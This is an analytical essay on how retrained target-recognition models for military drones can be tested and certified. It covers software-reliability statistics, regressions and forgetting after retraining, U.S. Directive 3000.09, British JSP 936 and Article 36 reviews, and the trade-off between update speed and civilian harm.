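Testing adds its full length to an update's delay only if every other step has to wait for it. Technicians could install the new model alongside the old one during testing and switch it on after it passes. Developers could also release a model after seven days and run the other 21 days of trials afterwards, if they could withdraw it. Those later trials would not add to the lag, but the drones would fly for three weeks with a less thoroughly tested model.

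### The classic limits

Statisticians and engineers worked out the limits of this kind of testing for software that could crash an aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, one copy would have to run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it could be expected to fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

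Fixing faults during testing does not avoid the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

An expendable drone doesn't need to be that reliable, but a short update cycle makes even modest reliability claims hard to support. If developers tested for all 56 days between two countermeasures, they would complete 2,240 trials, which could only rule out failure rates above 0.13%. If drones passed 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, a model with that failure rate would still mark more than one a day as a target.

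Littlewood and Strigini express the same difficulty as odds. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again before its first failure. A week of 280 trials without a failure therefore gives roughly even odds that the next 280 encounters will also pass without one. A large fleet could have that many encounters in a morning.

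Littlewood and Strigini also consider how far to trust a developer's past success. If all n previous products met their requirements, the estimated chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a drone maker whose last ten updates all worked, that is 11/12, or about 92%. They think such estimates are probably optimistic, because each new product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.

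### Carrying evidence from the old version to the new one

Developers would need fewer new trials if they could count some of the evidence from the previous version. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about this, noting that there was no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault. Retraining may adjust every parameter in a detector at once, so two versions can have the same structure and still behave differently.

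Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed a way to use old evidence without assuming too much. Ordinary Bayesian methods require an assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate before testing begins. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates the worst result across every set of probabilities consistent with them.

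In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Before any new tests, the worst-case expected failure rate is 11.1%, because the method gives as much probability as these beliefs allow to the new version failing every time. Ten tests without a failure reduce this to 0.51%, since software that always fails could not have passed them. An assessor who initially considered all failure rates equally likely would expect a failure rate of 8.3% after the same ten tests.

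After 1,000 clean tests, the worst case is about 0.10%, and it can never fall below the 0.1% that the assessor claimed for the old version. The assessor can avoid this floor by giving some probability to the old version being perfect. That may be reasonable for a very simple safety program, but it is hard to justify for a neural network that recognises vehicles.

A drone developer would also struggle to support the first belief. Being 99% confident that a failure rate is below 0.1% requires 4,603 trials without a failure, which would take 115 days at 40 trials a day. Developers who replace a model every 56 days could not finish those trials before the next replacement.

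Suppose instead that the developer is 95% sure the old version's failure rate is no more than 1%, which about a week of clean trials could support, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. By the same method, the worst-case expected failure rate is 16% before testing, 1.15% after one clean day of 40 trials and 1.02% after seven, so a second day of testing adds little. This result depends heavily on the belief that the new version is no worse, and the developer needs good grounds for it.

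A record of past updates could help if it showed how often a new version was worse on the failure in question. The old and new versions must also operate in the same environment. Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be at least as good. This is because an improvement may turn a terrible version into a mediocre one that can pass the test, which makes a test without failures less informative.

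In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) extend the approach to software that stays the same while its environment changes, as happens with a frozen model. They criticise an industrial safety standard that accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They argue that small changes rarely ruin reliability, so the old evidence should still count to some extent.

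In one example, a self-driving car moves from one city to another. At first, more clean miles in the old city reduce the number needed in the new one, sometimes to zero. Beyond a certain point, more miles in the old city increase the number needed. This happens because the stated beliefs allow for a car that is extremely safe in the old city but unsafe in the new one, and the method has to account for that possibility.

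The car's makers need some confidence that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. A drone developer facing a new countermeasure usually can't have that confidence, because the opponent introduced the countermeasure to make recognition harder. Evidence about the old version is more useful for things the opponent hasn't changed, such as civilian cars, but only if retraining hasn't changed how the model handles them.

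### Cases that an update breaks

Suppose an old model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and a new one classifies 920 correctly, raising accuracy from 90% to 92%. If the new model corrected 40 of the old errors (4% of the images), it must also have got 20 images (2%) wrong that the old model got right. Software engineers call such losses regressions, and machine-learning researchers call each one a negative flip.

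The two accuracy figures alone aren't enough to work out how many cases the update broke. An update that fixed 20 images and broke none would also raise accuracy from 90% to 92%. If the update broke 2% of cases, a test of 40 randomly chosen cases would include none of the broken ones about 45% of the time. Twenty broken images could also all show the same white van, and its owner would then be much worse off even though overall accuracy had improved.

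Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They trained an old model on half of the 1,000 categories and a larger new model on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of all images went from right to wrong, which means that about 9.4% went from wrong to right. When the new model was the same size as the old one, 9.2% of images went from right to wrong, and the error rate on the original categories rose to 28.4%.

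Adding a new category can make a model worse at recognising existing ones. In a smaller experiment, adding a category for dogs interfered with the model's ability to recognise cats. Similarly, if developers add a "decoy" class to protect a detector against inflatable tanks, the detector could classify some real tanks as decoys.

Ricci and colleagues gave new categories an artificial advantage during training, which forced the model to learn a wider separation for the old ones. They also trained the new model to stay close to the old one, especially where the old one had been right. This method cut negative flips from 6.1% to 3.5% with the larger model and from 9.2% to 6.0% with the same-sized one. They trained every model from scratch, which tends to produce the most flips, so a drone developer who starts from the previous version may see fewer. Their experiments covered image classification,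 whereas a detector also has to find the object.

An update can cause regressions even if the model isn't retrained. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) examines software that filters and combines a fixed detector's results. In one of its comparisons, one method detected 154 people that another missed but missed 152 that the other detected, for a net gain of two. A developer who changes only the code around a frozen model therefore also needs to compare the versions case by case.

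It is hard to predict which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five language-model updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, each update broke between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 solutions counted as correct under the old version. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, worked best for every task and update.

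Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, and it produced a clear gain in only one of three examples they discuss. A drone could carry two small models, but the same problem of choosing which model's answer to use would remain.

Running both versions on the same stored images is a faster safeguard. At 30 images a second, two models can process 10,000 images in about 11 minutes, and people then need to examine only the images on which the answers differ. This can find regressions on known vehicles and old paint schemes while adding less than a day to the lag.

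### Forgetting after retraining

Some regressions come from the way developers retrain. A model trained further only on new images can lose much of what it learned from the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happened in the patch experiments described earlier when researchers left old patches out of later training.

Incomplete labels can cause forgetting in detectors. The 2026 paper *Symbiosis-Inspired Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Object Detection* describes training images that contain both old and new kinds of object but have labels only for the new ones. The detector then learns to treat the old objects as background or confuses them with the new class. If labellers drew rectangles around only the striped trucks in a convoy, retraining on those images would teach the detector that the plain green trucks beside them are not trucks.

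A change in apparent size can also cause forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) trained detectors on one collection of thermal images of drones after another, and identified differences in object size between collections as a primary cause. Jamming might create such a difference in new footage of trucks, because it tends to cut off the closest views. A model retrained mainly on distant trucks could become worse at recognising near ones, although the study did not test that.

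The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old images into the new training set. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto, 2025) combined this with training the new YOLO detector to imitate the old one's outputs, and found that it significantly reduced forgetting. *Learning on the Fly* (2026), a study of object detection for indoor drones, compares ways to choose the old images when there is room for only a few. One method takes up to 800 old images and keeps the 200 on which the current model finds the smallest share of objects.

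Retraining does not always make a model forget what it learned before. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) retrained YOLOv8 to recognise fruit and found that it lost little of its ability on COCO, its original training dataset, even without special precautions. Fruit may interfere less with the existing classes than a decoy tank would with a real one. Developers can't tell from such results whether their own update has caused forgetting, so they have to test each version on the old material.

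### How a long test can mislead

A long test precisely measures how well a model recognizes the targets in the test, but the targets at the front may have changed by the time it ends. Butler and Finelli noted that software whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing than software with a constant rate. They were discussing changes during a mission, but changes during a test cause a similar problem.

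Suppose testers measure what share of trucks a detector recognises, using only paint schemes known on the first day. The detector recognises 80% of trucks with those schemes. A new scheme appears that same day and spreads to all enemy trucks over 28 days. As in the earlier example, the detector recognises only 30% of trucks with the new scheme. The ranges in the table reflect the usual 95% margin of error at 40 trials a day.

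| Length of test | Result of the test | Recognition at the front on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 68% to 92% | 78% |
| 7 days | 75% to 85% | 68% |
| 28 days | 78% to 82% | 30% |

The one-day result is correct but imprecise, whereas the more precise 28-day result is wrong by about 50 percentage points. No number of extra trials on the old paint schemes would reveal that error. The new paint would also affect a model released after one day, but that model would have been useful for part of the month.

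Testers could add the new scheme as soon as someone photographs it. If they did so on day 20 and the detector failed, the developers would have to retrain it. The first 19 days of trials would then have tested a version nobody would install. How much of that evidence still counted would depend on what the retraining had changed.

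## Official rules and test reports: what certification asks when software changes

Whenever developers retrain a model, someone has to decide how much of the earlier testing still counts and whether soldiers may use the new version. A certification is a formal finding, based on recorded evidence, that soldiers may use a particular version. Some of the most detailed public rules are American. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that choose their own targets and those that help a person choose. Ukrainian drone makers don't have to follow it, but their drones are useful examples for working out what it requires.

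### Which drones need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once an operator has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone with lock-on guidance is therefore semi-autonomous, and so is a Hornet whose crew confirms each truck, even though its software finds the candidates. A drone sent to attack any tank in an area is autonomous, because choosing a general class of target doesn't count as selecting a target.

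Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review. The second exemption would probably cover an interceptor that protects a staffed base from a mass Shahed attack while an operator watches. Most of the drones now flying in Ukraine would fall under one of these exemptions if they were American. They would still need testing and a legal review, because the directive requires both even for semi-autonomous weapons.

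A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, which had existed since 2012, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

### Whether a retrained model counts as a new version

An autonomous weapon that has passed the senior review must pass it again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, so much that they fall outside the scope of the approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially" or mention retraining.

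Suppose developers retrain an approved detector on pictures of striped trucks. The drone still looks for trucks on the same roads, and the model has the same structure. But every parameter may have changed, and the stripes are a countermeasure that nobody expected when officials signed the approval. Whether that approval still applies depends mostly on how broadly it was worded. An approval for "trucks, including trucks under camouflage" probably covers the new model, but one that lists the paint schemes in the test probably doesn't. So a programme office that expects to retrain often has good reason to ask for broad wording at the start.

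Under a strict reading of the countermeasure clause, every new paint scheme would require two more rounds of senior approval. A Russian workshop could then send an American drone back for review by changing a paint scheme. The officials who wrote the clause presumably had larger changes in mind.

The military service that owns the weapon is the first to judge whether a software update needs approval, since it has to submit any system that does. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a review is necessary, but only when the service asks, so a service that believes its update is minor may never consult anyone else.

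Separate rules govern testing, and they come closer to covering retraining. After a weapon completes its initial operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers are to use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. The amount of extra testing depends on what the directive calls operating states. A drone's states might be searching, tracking and attacking, and a "state transition matrix" describes how it can move from one to another. A new or revised state requires its own tests. A change to the transitions, such as letting the drone go from tracking to attacking without a pilot's confirmation, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

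This works well for conventional software, where a programmer who adds a state knows it, but less well for a neural network. Retraining can change every parameter without changing the states or transitions, so the update looks minor even if the detector has begun to confuse farm trucks with army trucks. Only the general requirement for "appropriate" testing would cover such a change, and the Pentagon's test office has considerable freedom to decide what is appropriate.

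The directive also allows for the possibility that a frozen model can become unsafe. The service has to monitor the weapon and identify when changes in its operating environment call for more testing. New decoys could be such a change. The approval rules apply mainly to modified weapons, but under the testing rules an unmodified weapon may also need new tests because its old results no longer apply.

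These rules partly support fast updates. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour in good time. Tests of AI systems must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram their algorithms on new data. The directive sets no number of days for either requirement, but a developer who could retrain a model in a day and then needed two months to install it on drones stored in crates would struggle to argue that corrections were timely.

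### Waivers

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch calls this a significant loophole. In a war where the opponent changes its camouflage every few weeks, urgent needs would arise continually.

The waiver is narrower than that criticism might suggest. It covers the senior approvals and the section on how officials conduct them. The requirement to test changes and the instruction to review the legality of modifications are both outside that section, so a drone with a waiver would still need testing and legal review, at least on paper.

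Congress has since enacted a provision titled "Notification of waivers", described in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The provision adds legal reviews to an earlier reporting requirement on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Notification makes it harder for the Pentagon to use waivers routinely without Congress noticing, though it doesn't prevent a waiver.

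### The order to rewrite the directive

The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March that the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023. On 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a newer version may already have replaced the 2023 rules.

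The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also demands rigorous testing. Under one provision, no company may "materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer would therefore need the government's approval before sending a retrained model to American drones, if the change was material. But "materially" is no more precise than "substantially", and the manufacturer would often be the first to know how much an update had changed the model.

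The same memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". The camouflage experiments suggest that this definition, taken literally, would be very hard for a small detector to meet. The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline for standard methods for testing AI, including for maintaining systems already in use. Those methods could do more than the directive's general wording to settle how much testing a retrained model needs.

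Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected within a week. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect soldiers and civilians if the new version compressed testing. He also warned that an adversary could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians, hoping that the host government would then withdraw the basing and overflight permission on which the United States depends. Ordinary reliability testing can miss this danger. An average failure rate of 1% offers little reassurance if an adversary can find the rare case in which a model fails badly and choose when it happens.

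Some members of Congress want parts of the directive to have the force of law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that a defence bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in the directive. A law would stop officials from dropping the phrase in an annual revision, but would not specify what level is appropriate when a model has just changed.

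CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system separate from the drone. That would make it harder to treat a retrained detector as a spare part. But software changes far more often than airframes do, so this definition could lead to many more reviews unless the Pentagon also made most of them short.

### Britain's rules and legal weapons review

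The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Its cover note calls for the ministry to adopt AI "at pace" while assuring Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely. AGORA's summary, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, lists the document's subjects as ethics, quality, safety, security and assurance across a system's life. The summary does not specify which changes would make a retrained model a new version.

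The guidance around JSP 936 favours ongoing oversight over a single approval. *Principles into Practice*, a tool made with the ministry's research laboratory Dstl, advises teams to assess performance regularly after deployment, report malfunctions and act on what they learn. It also notes that JSP 936 allows different digital systems to have different lifecycles. The law firm Burges Salmon interprets the ministry's newer handbook for AI practitioners similarly, as saying that risks change over time and teams must keep managing them.

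With this approach, drone developers don't have to argue over whether an update is "substantial", because every update calls for another look at the evidence. Its weakness is that a team can keep reviewing the evidence without ever needing agreement from anyone outside. However, hard cases would probably reach the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers, whose work it has summarised in a corporate report.

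Legal weapons review serves a different purpose from either system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Britain, Ukraine and Russia are parties. The United States isn't, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of new and modified weapons.

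Article 36 mentions only a "new" weapon. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that a state should also review a weapon it has modified since an earlier review. The guide isn't binding, and it predates recognition models of this kind. Each state decides what is new and who conducts the review, and it doesn't have to publish the result.

One sensible test is whether the update could change the lawyers' answer on whether the weapon is lawful. The law forbids weapons that an attacker can't direct at a specific military target. Retraining the tracker hardly affects that judgement when a pilot selects every target. But if the drone selects targets itself, the lawyers also have to assess its tendency to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, and any update that might increase that tendency deserves their attention.

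By that test, changes other than retraining can matter too. In the invented example earlier, lowering the confidence threshold quadrupled the number of civilian vehicles marked as targets. A rule that required lawyers to review every retrained model but ignored threshold settings would have missed that change.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media that there is clearly a need for clarity. States are still negotiating possible rules on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and no binding treaty specifically covers these weapons.

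### How Ukraine admits drones and guidance modules

Ukraine's main formal step is codification, which places a product in an official catalogue so that the armed forces can buy and use it in quantity. According to CSIS, Ukrainian authorities codify autonomy modules in line with NATO standards and treat them as components separate from the drones that carry them. They have also set guidelines for integrating the modules.

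The TFL-1 lock-on module fits drones from dozens of manufacturers. If each combination counted as a new product, the company would have to file dozens of applications, but as a separate component the module can enter the catalogue once. However, the official record then contains less about how the module behaves with a particular camera on a particular airframe, which is where some recognition failures will appear.

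CSIS credits these steps with speeding up procurement but gives no figure in days, and it doesn't mention any new approval for software updates. Manufacturers report some releases every few weeks, which suggests that at least some updates reach soldiers without a long formal process. The rules may exempt software changes, or nobody may be enforcing them at the front. The difference matters for recognition models because an exemption written for radio fixes might also cover a new detector.

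Ukraine's position is stricter and simpler than the American one on updates that remove human verification of targets. The defence ministry's rules require a person to verify targets in the final stage, so such an update would violate them however well the model performed. No comparable public rule covers an update that keeps the pilot but changes what the software recommends.

A weapon can also become autonomous without a software change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the US military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely through doctrine and policy, although they can technically work without an operator. A commander could make such a weapon autonomous by changing an instruction. The US directive forbids this without specific approval, but an inspector who compared only software versions would not detect the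 change.

### Are standards an advantage or a burden?

Ukraine's Arms Monitor asked The Fourth Law, the maker of TFL-1, whether Ukraine's participation in international agreements could limit its AI development. The company strongly disagreed, saying that such frameworks raise standards for testing and oversight, improve cooperation with partners and support reliable deployment. It called them "a competitive advantage, not a constraint".

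The company has commercial reasons for this view. It has investors and offices in Europe and North America, and a foreign defence ministry is more likely to buy a module that comes with test records. An established company can also afford testing more easily than a new competitor can. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and soldiers benefit from records too, since they have no other way to tell whether this month's version is better than last month's.

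Some Ukrainian military experts, by contrast, told the newsletter that international frameworks could slow AI development and put Ukraine at a disadvantage against an enemy that ignores them. But these frameworks are mostly very general. The statement Ukraine joined at a 2024 summit in Seoul set goals of AI security, innovation and inclusiveness, which don't require anyone to delay a drone update. The objection would be stronger against a possible future rule that required, say, a month of trials for every version.

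In dev.ua's *Our drones are fast food, and this is our advantage*, Vladyslav Piotrovsky, chief executive of the Ukrainian company DWARF Engineering, argues that Western military standards make drones very expensive by requiring them to survive years of storage at extreme temperatures or immersion in salt water. Ukrainian drones go almost straight from the factory to the front, "like McDonald's", so most of that durability would be wasted.

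He is probably right about salt water, but his argument is about hardware and doesn't apply to recognition. A drone that will explode next week doesn't need a casing that lasts ten years, but it needs to tell an army truck from a bread van just as much as an expensive drone does. A government could drop most of the environmental requirements and keep the recognition tests, and Ukrainian manufacturers would lose little of their price advantage.

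Piotrovsky also says that delivering updates to the front at scale is one of the main challenges for Ukrainian developers. His company's answer is an operating system, modelled on Android, that can install new software on thousands of boards with different electronics. This would shorten the update lag for both good and faulty models. A faulty detector that once reached a single brigade could reach every compatible drone in the country, so checking models before release becomes more important. The system could also make a faulty version quicker to withdraw.

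### The F-35's stored threat libraries

Older official records on the F-35 fighter describe the same problem. The aircraft identifies radars and other emitters partly by comparing their signals with stored libraries called mission data files. Like a frozen model's parameters, these files stay the same until someone loads a new set. A US government laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida builds the files for American aircraft, with a different set for each part of the world. Testers then try them in the laboratory and in flight.

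The Pentagon's operational test office repeatedly criticised this work in its annual reports. Its report for fiscal year 2015 described significant but correctable deficiencies in the laboratory. The programme had received $45 million for improvements in fiscal year 2013 but had not ordered the necessary equipment in time. Later reports described the laboratory's tools as so cumbersome that creating, testing and verifying a new set of files took months.

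Months would be far too long for a drone whose opponent repaints every eight weeks, but the test office blamed the F-35 delay largely on poor tools and late equipment. It wanted the laboratory to work faster and to test the files against denser, more realistic mixtures of signals. The F-35 is therefore weak evidence that careful verification has to take months. It more strongly suggests that neglecting testing equipment for years can leave even a wealthy programme unable to update quickly or well.

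An opponent can also make a verified library out of date without building anything new. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the wing whose F-35s flew along NATO's eastern border in early 2022, later told *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that an aircraft had failed to identify an SA-20 air-defence system that intelligence had already located. He suggested that the SA-20 might have been operating in a reserve mode, which its owner keeps unused in peacetime so that nobody can record it. If so, testers could not have included that signal in their trials, however long they took.

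The comparison with drones has limits. Engineers can often trace a wrong identification to a single entry in a library and correct it, but a neural network has no separate entry for "striped KamAZ" that they can inspect. In that respect, a retrained detector should be harder to verify than a new mission data file, even though the drone costs a tiny fraction of what the aircraft does.

### Whether a stale model is worse than a lightly tested one

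People who favour fast release argue that delay also harms people, because soldiers keep using a version the enemy has already learned to defeat while testers examine the new one. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar allowance. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. Andrew Hoskins, the Edinburgh professor who doubts that a human in the loop makes much difference, made the political version of the argument to UNITED24 Media, saying, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible".

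This argument is strong for soldiers. Whether it also holds for civilians depends on how the old model is failing. A detector that misses painted trucks lets supplies reach the enemy, and Ukrainian soldiers may die as a result, but these misses don't lead to more attacks on farmers. Decoys, however, cause false alarms, as does an army's switch to carrying supplies in ordinary vans. In those cases an old model may become more dangerous to civilians every week.

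An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a drone fleet passes 100 civilian vehicles a day, and the old model marks 5% of them as targets. A retrained version has a 90% chance of being good, marking 1%, and a 10% chance of being bad, marking 20%. Testers fly it past 40 independent civilian vehicles a day and reject it after one day if it has marked more than two. This one-day test correctly separates good versions from bad ones more than 99% of the time. The table gives the expected number of civilian vehicles marked over 56 days.

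| Policy | Civilian vehicles marked |
|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 280 |
| Install the new version untested | 162 |
| Test for one day, then install it if it passes | 84 |
| Test for 28 days, then install it if it passes | 179 |

In this case, the advocates of speed are right that a long test does more harm than no test, but a single day of testing halves the harm of an untested release.

The result changes if the old model also marks only 1% of civilian vehicles, as it might if its only defect were missing painted trucks. The old model would then mark 56 civilian vehicles over the period, while the new version, installed untested, would still mark an expected 162. Finding more trucks would therefore mean marking an expected 106 more civilian vehicles.

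The ability to withdraw a version matters almost as much as testing it. In the case where the old model marks 5%, if the developer releases the new version untested but notices within a week if it is bad and goes back to the old one, the expected total falls from 162 to about 89, close to the result for a day of testing. However, the fault then appears when the drones are in use instead of during testing, and some of the marked vehicles may have people in them. Withdrawal also requires someone to notice the fault, which is unlikely if the drones destroy themselves and jamming blocks their video.

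### Whether a weekly cycle can protect civilians

Statistics support those who put distinction first. With the trial counts given earlier, even a week of testing without a failure can't rule out a 1% failure rate. That is a poor basis for claiming that a drone that attacks whatever it marks can distinguish civilians from soldiers.

Some doubt that any amount of testing could be enough. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they can't understand subtle signs of human intention. A man carrying a long object may be holding a rifle or a pipe, and how he moves may matter more than his outline. If a model's training labels record only shapes, another thousand trials will measure this weakness more precisely but won't remove it. Human Rights Watch wants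 a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others.

A slow cycle may not supply the evidence either, because the targets may change before a long test ends. This is less of a problem for civilian vehicles, which change less than military ones because most drivers aren't trying to deceive anyone. A collection of pictures of local vans, buses and tractors stays useful for a long time. Developers could build it over months and run every new version against it in minutes, so some of the evidence about civilians can be gathered outside the weekly cycle. The pictures have to come from many places and seasons, and some flight trials would still be necessary.

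A second reply is to keep a pilot who must approve the software's targets, so that the software can recommend them after a short test. The protection this gives depends on the video link and on whether the pilot has time to look. If pilots accept nearly everything the software marks, as Hoskins expects, letting it recommend targets requires almost as much evidence as letting it decide.

### Testing in tiers

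One compromise is to match the length of the test to the kind of change. The American directive partly does this through its operating states. A version for recognition models would need different categories of change, based on how each affects what the drone might attack.

| Change | Possible check before release | Who might approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio settings only | Confirm that the detector's outputs on stored images are unchanged | Developer |
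| Retraining with the same classes and threshold | Compare old and new versions on stored images, then fly for a day past civilian vehicles and known decoys | Developer and a military tester |
| New class or lower threshold | Longer flight trials and a legal check of the likely errors | Independent tester and lawyers |
| Attacks without a pilot's confirmation | Full operational test and full legal review | Senior officials |

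Under this scheme, a new model trained on pictures of striped trucks could reach the front after a day or two of checks. The slower tiers would apply to changes to which objects the drone can attack or who decides.

If updates are sorted only by description, developers under pressure will describe every change as small. Sorting them by measured behaviour as well would help. If the old and new versions disagree on an unusually large share of stored images of civilian vehicles, the update could move up a tier automatically. An independent tester would have to hold those images, or developers could train on them and make the comparison meaningless.

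Small changes can also add up. Suppose the rules let each update mark one more civilian vehicle in every hundred than the previous version. After ten updates, a model that began by marking 1% could be marking 11%, even though every update passed. Testers can prevent this by comparing each version with the last fully reviewed version as well as the one just before it.

The hardest case is a new kind of decoy that developers can counter only by adding a class to the model. Under the scheme, the update would then need a longer test just when soldiers need it most. Commanders could issue the new model early, without waiving the test, if a pilot confirms every target until the longer trials are complete. That would work for most drones flying today. For a drone designed to operate out of contact with a pilot, commanders would have to choose between using the old model, using the partly tested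 one and grounding the drone.
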